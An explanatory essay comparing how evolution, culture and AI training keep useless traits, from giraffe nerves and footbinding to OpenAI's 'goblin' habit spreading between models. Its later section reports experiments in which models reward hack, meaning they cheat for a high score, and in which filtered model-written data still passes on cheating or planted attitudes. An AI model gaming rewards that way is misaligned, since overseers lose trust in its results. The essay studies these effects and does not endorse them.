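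In large populations, selection can favour very small energy savings. According to *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, a cell uses 71 units of energy to make tryptophan, the amino acid that needs the most, and 12 to make glycine, which needs the least. If *E. coli* has 10,000 copies of a protein, swapping one tryptophan for a glycine in each copy saves 590,000 units out of about 30 billion, or 0.002 per cent. An effective population of about 40,000 is enough for selection to favour the swap, provided that the protein still works. In two species of bacteria, the proteins that cells make in bulk use amino acids that take less energy to make, by nearly 10 per cent on average. The difference is only 1 per cent in yeast and 3 per cent in a flour beetle.

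Small disadvantages can also add up. If a mouse population acquires 1,000 useless features one at a time, each with a disadvantage of 0.000001, each is below the threshold, but together they lower fitness by about 0.1 per cent. Selection could remove all of them if they were inherited as a unit, but it acts on each one separately.

Researchers still dispute how well this explains real genomes. *Half a Century of Controversy* reports that some DNA sequences that control genes have stayed the same in rodents but decayed in primates, which have smaller populations, as the threshold predicts. But *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* found no reliable link between population size and genome size after allowing for shared ancestry. The threshold follows from the mathematics of chance, but other things evidently affect how much useless DNA a species carries.

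### Traits that come with other traits

A harmful gene can also spread because it is linked to a helpful one. If a bacterium with a gene that lowers its fitness by 1 per cent acquires a mutation that raises its fitness by 5 per cent, its descendants inherit both, because bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide. The descendants have a net advantage of about 4 per cent, so the harmful gene may become universal along with the helpful one. Sexual reproduction eventually separates such pairs by mixing the parents' genes, but this can take many generations if the genes are close together on a chromosome.

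Sometimes a gene has both a useless and a useful effect, and genetic mixing can't separate them. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* compares how fast mutations have changed proteins in a pale Chinese cavefish and in surface fish. Its measure is near 0 when selection removes almost every change to a protein, and near 1 when selection doesn't affect those changes. For genes that mainly affect colour, the average was 0.25 in surface fish and 0.55 in cavefish. Genes that have other functions besides colour had the lowest values in both. The cavefish no longer needs its colour, but it still needs those other functions.

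The way a body develops can also preserve an inefficient design. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. In the ancestors of mammals, which had no necks, this route was direct. To shorten it now, the embryo would have to build the nerve on the other side of the artery, and no small change does that. The two-finger typist faces a similar obstacle, because switching to a faster method would slow them down at first.

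Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made such constraints famous in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Any dome that rests on round arches has tapering triangular spaces between the arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they objected that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, invented a purpose for each, and, when one story failed, looked for another instead of asking whether the trait had a purpose at all.

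*Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null* recommends treating neutral change as the starting hypothesis. This is a sensible precaution, but it can lead researchers to mistake useful traits for useless ones. For example, *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* estimates that *E. coli* keeps at least 13 per cent of its protein in reserve in case conditions change. Someone who studied the bacteria only on glucose might call this protein waste.

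### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Some harmful traits persist because they benefit the genes that cause them. An animal normally passes any one copy of a gene to half of its offspring. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so males that carry it pass it to most of their young.

Suppose that a rare gene reaches 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring but leaves the carriers with 20 per cent fewer offspring. An ordinary rare gene with no effect on fitness keeps the same number of copies on average, because two offspring per parent, each with a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, make one copy. For the cheating gene, the number of copies per generation is multiplied by:

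2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44

A gene can spread quickly while making its carriers worse off. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, can also multiply without helping the organism. They make up a large part of many animal genomes.

Ordinary gradient descent has nothing like this. A circuit doesn't produce copies of itself that compete with other circuits, and each update changes all the weights according to the same objective.

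### Useless code in evolved programs

Genetic programming falls between biological evolution and AI training because it applies natural selection to software. Researchers start with a collection of random programs and score each one on a task. They choose the better ones as parents and make new programs by replacing a piece of one parent with a piece of another, which is called crossover. They repeat the process for many generations.

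The programs often keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving much, a problem called bloat. Much of the extra code does nothing. In the formula x + 0 × (y + 7), for example, the part in brackets can grow to any length without changing the result.

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has 10 working instructions, and crossover at any of them ruins it. If it also has 90 useless instructions, crossover at a random point leaves it working 90 per cent of the time. Deleting the useless code wouldn't change the program's own score, but more of its offspring would fail.

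Another explanation is that harmless replacements tend to add code. A replacement is harmless if it removes only useless code, which limits how much it can remove but not how much it can insert.

Crossover also creates many very short programs. These usually score badly and leave no offspring, so the average length of the survivors rises. A more general explanation is that any given task can be done by far more long programs than short ones, so a search that moves at random among equally good programs will mostly find long ones. These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes. Only the last has an obvious counterpart in neural networks, where many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs.

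The usual remedy is a penalty on size. Suppose that one program has 100 instructions and passes 80 tests, while another has 20 instructions and passes 78. Without a penalty the longer one wins. If each instruction costs 0.05 points, the longer program scores 75 and the shorter one 77. The break-even penalty is 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025 points per instruction. For a whole population, the corresponding value is:

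penalty = covariance of size and score ÷ variance of size

The covariance measures how much size and score rise together. At this penalty, longer programs do not score better on average, so selection no longer favours length, although crossover may still cause some growth. A much larger penalty has the same drawback as a harsh length penalty on a reasoning model. At 5 points per instruction, a one-instruction program that passes 6 tests would beat both programs.

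### When selection and gradient descent coincide

Under certain conditions, natural selection makes the same changes on average as gradient descent. One example is a population of N identical individuals in which each new mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. Each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower a trait by a small amount δ. Fitness changes smoothly with the trait, so a mutation changes fitness by gδ or −gδ, where g is the slope of fitness with respect to the trait.

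If the effect on fitness is much smaller than 1/N, a mutation's chance of spreading to everyone is about 1/N plus its advantage. The average change per mutation is then:

½ × δ × (1/N + gδ) − ½ × δ × (1/N − gδ) = δ² × g

The effect of luck, 1/N, cancels out. The trait moves in proportion to the slope, as a weight does in gradient descent with a step size of δ². If mutations affect many traits independently, the same calculation applies to each.

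This result leaves out much of real evolution. Many variants usually exist at once, and sex mixes them. An animal's fitness depends on what other animals do, so the slope can change as the population changes. Genes can compete within an organism, and animals learn during their lives. A single mutation can also have a large effect, so evolution can sometimes reach a solution that small steps would not.

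For useless traits, the most important difference between evolution and training is that mutations continue to damage a gene after it stops mattering, whereas plain gradient descent leaves an unused weight alone. Random changes to a working gene are much more likely to damage it than to improve it.

The table compares the two processes on the points that matter most for useless behaviour:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
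|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutations and, in many species, the mixing of parents' genes | Needs none to calculate the slopes, but in reinforcement learning the model must vary its attempts |
| Population | Many individuals compete | Usually a single network |
| Running costs | Always count if they reduce the number of offspring | Count only if they affect the objective |
| What breaks unused machinery | Mutation | Weight decay, noise, or training that changes shared weights |
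| Credit for each part | Organisms succeed or fail as a whole, but sex tests each gene in many combinations | Each weight gets its own slope, but a reward for the final answer credits the whole attempt |

Organisms face two pressures against useless traits that a neural network may not. A useless organ uses energy that could have gone into offspring, and mutations damage its genes even if it uses no energy. If organisms still keep useless traits for tens of thousands of generations, there is little reason to expect training to remove every useless behaviour. Gradient descent does have one advantage over evolution, because it calculates a separate slope for each weight and so can respond to a small inefficiency without waiting for a helpful mutation.

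### How fast a common trait disappears

Selection also removes a very common trait faster than reinforcement learning removes a very common habit. If a fraction p of a large population has a trait with disadvantage s, the fraction falls in each generation by about:

s × p(1 − p)

In the two-option model of reinforcement learning, the push on the logit already contains the factor p(1 − p). Converting the logit into a probability multiplies the change by the same factor again, so the habit's frequency falls in each update by about:

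step size × cost × [p(1 − p)]²

Both formulas slow down when nearly everyone has the trait or nearly every attempt contains the habit. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, selection slows about 25-fold and reinforcement learning about 640-fold. The next table shows how long each takes to bring the frequency down to 50 per cent, with s = 0.01 and, as in the earlier examples, a step size and a cost of 0.1 each:

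| Starting frequency | Generations of selection | Updates of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 220 | about 1,300 |
| 99 per cent | about 460 | about 10,800 |
| 99.9 per cent | about 690 | about 101,000 |

The useful comparison is how much each column grows from row to row, because a generation and an update are too different to compare directly. Starting at 99.9 per cent instead of 90 makes selection take about three times as long, but makes reinforcement learning take more than 70 times as long.

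Selection can remove a useless trait because individuals without it multiply. If only one animal in 1,000 lacks a useless organ, its descendants still increase by about 1 per cent per generation relative to the rest, even while they are rare. When a model leaves out a useless habit once in 1,000 attempts, training reinforces the omission slightly on that one occasion, but the successful attempt doesn't produce others by itself. If every animal has the organ, however, selection can't remove it until a mutation produces an animal without it.

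## How cultures and successive AI models pass on useless habits

Some wasteful or painful customs have lasted for centuries, even though people can change their customs, unlike their genes, as soon as they decide to. The reasons they last matter for AI because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so a habit can pass from one model to the next, much as a custom passes from parents to children.

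### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy an adult's useless actions along with the useful ones, which psychologists call overimitation. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) began by teaching children aged three to five to spot such actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He praised the children when they said which steps were unnecessary.

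He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again with a pointless step, and left the room. The children could get the turtle however they liked. Many repeated the pointless step, although few did so if they hadn't watched the adult. For the three objects in the experiment, watching him multiplied the odds of the pointless step by about 147, 22 and 5. Children who had been best at spotting unnecessary steps copied just as often as the others.

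The children did not seem to be copying merely to please the adult. In one follow-up, the experimenter said the study was over and asked each child to check quickly whether the turtles were back in place. Copying became less common with one object but did not fall significantly with the other two. When the experimenter warned a new group not to do anything "silly and extra", they copied as often as before. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children who watch an adult handle a new object automatically assume that each deliberate action helps to cause the result.

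Copying everything is often sensible if a learner can't tell which steps matter. Suppose that leaving out a useless step in a recipe saves 1 minute, but leaving out a necessary one wastes 60 minutes of work. If p is the probability that a step is useless, skipping it pays only when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 60

The cook would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that a step is useless before skipping it, so a useless step can survive for generations.

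Other researchers dispute the idea that children misunderstand the cause. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe several rival accounts, including one in which children treat the steps as rules that everyone ought to follow. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless actions even more faithfully than preschool children do, which is hard to attribute to a child's poor grasp of mechanics. Showing people that a step does nothing should stop them from copying it if they misunderstand the cause, but not if they think they are following a rule.

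Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out steps they recognise as irrelevant, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. A language model in supervised fine-tuning is more like children, who copy such steps, because its objective rewards exact copying of the examples, including any pointless steps. This copying doesn't require a mistaken belief about causes.

### Ideas that are easy to believe

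Some useless practices may spread because people find them naturally appealing. Western physicians bled their patients for centuries, although *Talk by Helena Miton* calls bloodletting inefficient and even dangerous. *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* considers three explanations: that bloodletting worked, that respected ancient physicians recommended it, or that something about the human mind makes it attractive.

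Records show that many unrelated cultures around the world practised bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. The prestige of Western physicians therefore cannot fully explain the practice. A real medical benefit cannot fully explain it either, because it would probably have led to more agreement about when and how to bleed a patient. The paper concludes that universal features of human thinking contributed.

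A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that in each generation a fraction u of the healers who did not learn bloodletting take it up anyway, and a fraction v of those who did learn it give it up. The share who practise it then settles at:

u ÷ (u + v)

If u is 4 per cent and v is 1 per cent, the share settles at 80 per cent, whether it starts at zero or 100 per cent. Neither u nor v has to depend on whether the patients recover.

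But healers may also have had what looked like good evidence. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients recover without treatment and bloodletting reduces this to 85 per cent. A healer who bleeds everyone still sees 85 of every 100 patients recover, and has no untreated patients to compare them with. To detect the difference reliably, he would need about 680 treated patients and 680 untreated ones. Healers everywhere had this problem, so the worldwide spread of bloodletting does not show how much its natural appeal contributed. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty when a habit appears in nearly every attempt, because there are few attempts without the habit for comparison.

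### Customs that nobody can drop alone

People may also keep a custom that most of them would rather give up. For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, usually starting between the ages of six and eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly, which caused years of pain and killed perhaps one girl in ten.

Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that footbinding was a convention, like driving on a particular side of the road. Parents believed that men would not marry a woman with natural feet, so a family that gave up the custom alone risked its daughter's chance of marriage. A driver who switches sides alone also risks an accident. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right. After several serious accidents, it withdrew the order within two weeks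 of giving it. Sweden managed to switch sides in 1967 because everyone switched at the same time.

Opponents of footbinding formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. This allowed families to give up the practice together. Missionaries founded the first society in 1874.

A small group can be enough to make such a pledge worthwhile. Suppose that 1,000 families seek marriage partners in the same area, and that a girl's prospects are worth

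10n ÷ (n + 50)

if n families would accept her. Binding her feet costs her 4 points. When everyone follows the custom, each girl gets 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. A girl with natural feet gets nothing, because no family accepts her. But if 62 families make the pledge, their daughters do slightly better than they would have done under the old custom, and if 200 families join, each daughter gets 8. If a campaign persuades people that the harm is worth 6 points instead of 4, only 28 families are needed to start.

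The theory explains how a custom that had lasted for centuries could end quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919. Mackie also applies the theory to female genital mutilation. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters.

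Later evidence casts doubt on the role of marriage in footbinding. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) uses data on 7,314 rural women. Outside Sichuan province, women with bound feet were not significantly more likely to marry into a wealthier family than women without them. Almost all the women interviewed married, although only 66 per cent of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. This counts against the idea that a girl needed bound feet to find a husband, at least in the custom's last decades. Her parents could still have believed it, and more than a third of the women connected footbinding with marriage.

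In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates propose instead that footbinding helped keep girls at work. Many village families depended on selling the thread and cloth their daughters made, and the custom died out when factories made this work unprofitable. One woman in the 2012 study recalled that each grain bag she wove as a girl sold for enough to buy ten days' rice for a family of eight. On this view, footbinding was useful to the household, though it harmed the girl. Whether a custom is useless depends on whose interests we count, just as the usefulness of a model's behaviour depends on the objective.

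The dispute is still open. Mackie responded to an early version of Gates's work by saying that it complemented his own theory, and *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) still treats footbinding as a way for women to compete for husbands. In that model, men valued bound feet, but the custom reduced the work women could do.

### Costs that show commitment

A custom can also be useful because it is burdensome. Members of a commune share their work and its results, so a lazy member can live off everyone else. Suppose membership is worth 100 points a year to a committed person and 60 to a freeloader. If the commune requires fasts, plain clothes and long services that reduce that value by 80 points for each member, the committed person still gains 20, while the freeloader would lose 20 and stays away. If the rules reduced it by only 10 points, both would still gain by joining.

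*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this idea with historical records of the rituals and restrictions in 83 nineteenth-century American communes. It is one of several studies suggesting that groups which demand more of their members often last longer. If the theory is right, abolishing the rules to save effort would weaken the group.

The effect of demanding rules is hard to separate from the effects of other things that religious communes have in common. In an earlier count of 143 communes, 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. But the difference could come from the authority of religious leaders, or from members being less disappointed by life in the commune because they expect their reward in the afterlife.

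*Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) studied 454 modern American communes and found that, after accounting for several other factors, religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune survived from 1995 to 2000. Survival varied with a commune's size, age and ownership of its land. This is only an indirect objection to Sosis and Bressler's work, because being religious is not the same as having demanding rules. The data also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities.

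### Cultures also lose useful skills

Over about 8,000 years, the people of Tasmania seem to have stopped making bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs. This loss of valuable skills suggests that cultures do not always keep what is useful and drop what is not.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains such losses with a model of imperfect copying. Most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, but a few become better by luck or talent, and the next generation then copies them. A larger population is more likely to include someone who improves on the expert. In a simple version of the model, the average change in skill per generation is:

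β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how much skill a typical learner fails to acquire, and β measures how much learners differ. If β = 1, a population needs about 620 learners to maintain a difficult craft with α = 7, but only about 31 to maintain an easier one with α = 4. A group of 200 people would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the difficult one, even if the difficult one were more useful.

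Critics argue that the archaeological evidence gives little reason to think population size explains such changes. Some abandoned tools may also have become less useful as conditions changed. The model still shows that a useful skill can be lost if it is hard to copy, much as a neural network can lose a useful ability when its training data no longer require it.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

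A developer can collect an older language model's answers, keep the ones that seem good, and train a newer model to imitate them. The newer model can then pick up habits from those answers, even if nobody intended to pass them on.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar. An OpenAI researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include these words in their investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

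The investigators traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions were to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

The company had trained this personality with a reward for playful answers. To see whether the reward favoured mentions of the creatures, the investigators compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with one of these words scored higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. A neutral reward should produce a figure closer to 50 per cent.

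This is good evidence that creature words were associated with high scores. It is weaker evidence that the words caused those scores, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the answers again would help show whether the word itself raised the scores, but OpenAI reports no such test.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to answers the model gave without them. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. This is not very surprising, since a model uses many of the same weights whatever its instructions are.

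OpenAI thinks that the reuse of answers then strengthened the habit through a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins in more of its attempts.
4. Developers use some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most of its mentions of frogs were justified.

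A loop like this does not always make a habit more common. Let s be the share of fine-tuning examples that an older model wrote, and let b be how much more common the habit is in the selected examples than in the model's ordinary answers. If the other examples never contain the habit, and the new model reproduces it as often as its examples do, then:

new frequency = s × b × old frequency

Suppose that goblins appear in 1 per cent of answers and that older models wrote 80 per cent of the training examples. If selection favours goblins by a factor of 1.5, their frequency grows by 20 per cent per generation and reaches about 2.5 per cent after five generations. If selection is neutral (a factor of 1), the frequency falls to about 0.3 per cent in the same time. A useless habit can therefore last for several generations without any reward, but it keeps spreading only if something favours it.

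OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when the company's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

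As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures in Codex, its coding tool, unless they were clearly relevant. The company also published a command that lets users remove this instruction. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, much as Leela's bonus for quick wins could reduce shuffling without changing the chess network.

The goblin habit seems to have earned a reward where it began, and was useless only in the other settings to which it spread, so the case does not show that training preserves a behaviour that never served the objective. It matters more for the elimination argument that OpenAI did not simply wait for further training to remove the habit.

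All of this comes from OpenAI, which had access to the models, rewards and data. The Decoder summarises its account but does not check it independently. OpenAI does not report training otherwise identical models with and without the reused answers, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the loop.

### Traits that survive filtering

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that selecting model-written training data for correct answers does not keep out the older model's other traits. This answers the objection that developers choose most such data because its answers are correct, not because they like the older model's habits.

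The article describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, then discarded every attempt in which it cheated. They trained a second model on the remaining chains of thought, without the instruction to cheat. The second model still became more inclined to cheat, probably because the first model had often considered cheating in the chains of thought that remained.

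In another experiment, a model wrote answers that expressed a favourable attitude towards some target. Other models then tried to filter out such answers, in some cases after the researchers told them the target. A model trained on the remaining answers still picked up the attitude.

These results weaken the objection, but they do not show that every habit would spread as easily. The researchers gave the first model a trait on purpose, which may have made that trait stronger than an accidental habit. The filters may also have missed traces of it that a better filter would catch.

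In principle, one model can pass a trait to another through text that contains no trace of it. Suppose two models start out identical, with two weights, x and y, both equal to zero. A model's liking for goblins is x, and its answer to an unrelated question is x + y. Developers train the first model to like goblins, which raises x to 1, so its answer also becomes 1. They then train the second model to give that same answer. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5, so the second model acquires half the first model's liking for goblins, although its training data never mentioned them.

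Filtering out mentions of goblins could not have prevented this, because the only training example was the number 1. But if the second model's preference for goblins depended on a different weight from the unrelated answer, training on that answer would not change the preference. This two-weight example shows only that such transmission is possible, not how strong it would be in a large language model.

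Models may also learn habits from what people write about them. Forethought cites experiments in which models trained on text saying that AI systems behave badly then behaved worse, though later training removed most of the effect. Similarly, articles about ChatGPT's habit of talking about goblins could teach a future model that ChatGPT does this.

### Old rules in new models

Forethought is more concerned with the rules and values that developers give their models than with verbal habits. Companies write these rules for current systems and expect to revise them. OpenAI says its rules are meant to cover no more than the next three months. Forethought argues that the rules could still last much longer and end up governing far more capable systems, which they would suit poorly. A rule that once prevented a mistake could then be vestigial, because newer models would no longer make that mistake.

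Companies may keep such rules because changing them takes effort. Many teams have to agree on a new version, and the old one's weaknesses are better known after billions of conversations. The people who wrote it may also be attached to it. As with the cook who was afraid to skip a step, leaving a rule alone usually seems safer than finding out whether it still matters.

Users and other companies can add to the pressure to keep old behaviours. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw an older model, GPT-4o, because people had grown used to its manner. Software companies also build products that depend on how a model behaves. For example, if a model always refuses harmful requests, a company may not build its own filter for them. A later model that refused fewer requests would then make extra work for that company, even if it were better for most other users. This is the kind of convention Mackie describes,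 because the old behaviour remains valuable as long as others rely on it.

It is uncertain how strong these effects will be. Forethought expects that developers can change an obvious, narrow behaviour fairly easily by training on examples of the opposite, but thinks more general attitudes could be much harder to change quickly. The habit of mentioning goblins is close to the easy end, since anyone can search for the word, but that habit still outlasted the personality that had encouraged it.

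### What developers can do that cultures cannot

Developers have much better tools for finding a model's useless habits than a village has for examining its customs. They can search the training data, count how often a habit appears and compare its frequency in successive models. They can also train a model without the suspect examples and see what changes, whereas a society can't raise a second generation under the same conditions but without one of its customs.

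These tools help only if developers know what to look for. OpenAI first counted goblins because one researcher happened to notice them and asked to include the word. A search for that word alone would have missed the pigeons. Filters can also remove useful text, such as an accurate answer about frogs. If a trait isn't visible in the training data, developers may have to use data from a different model or from people.

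A developer can also change every copy of a model at once, much as the Swedish government moved all traffic to the other side of the road. Chinese parents, by contrast, needed pledges because each family made its own decision. Conventions are therefore easier to change within one company's models, though not in the software that other companies have built around them.

Finally, people can keep a useless custom because dropping it would damage their reputation. A family that gave up footbinding could fear for its daughter's marriage, and a commune member who broke the rules could lose the others' trust. A language model faces no such social penalty when it stops mentioning goblins. The habit lasts only while the model's weights produce it, so developers don't have to persuade the model to stop.
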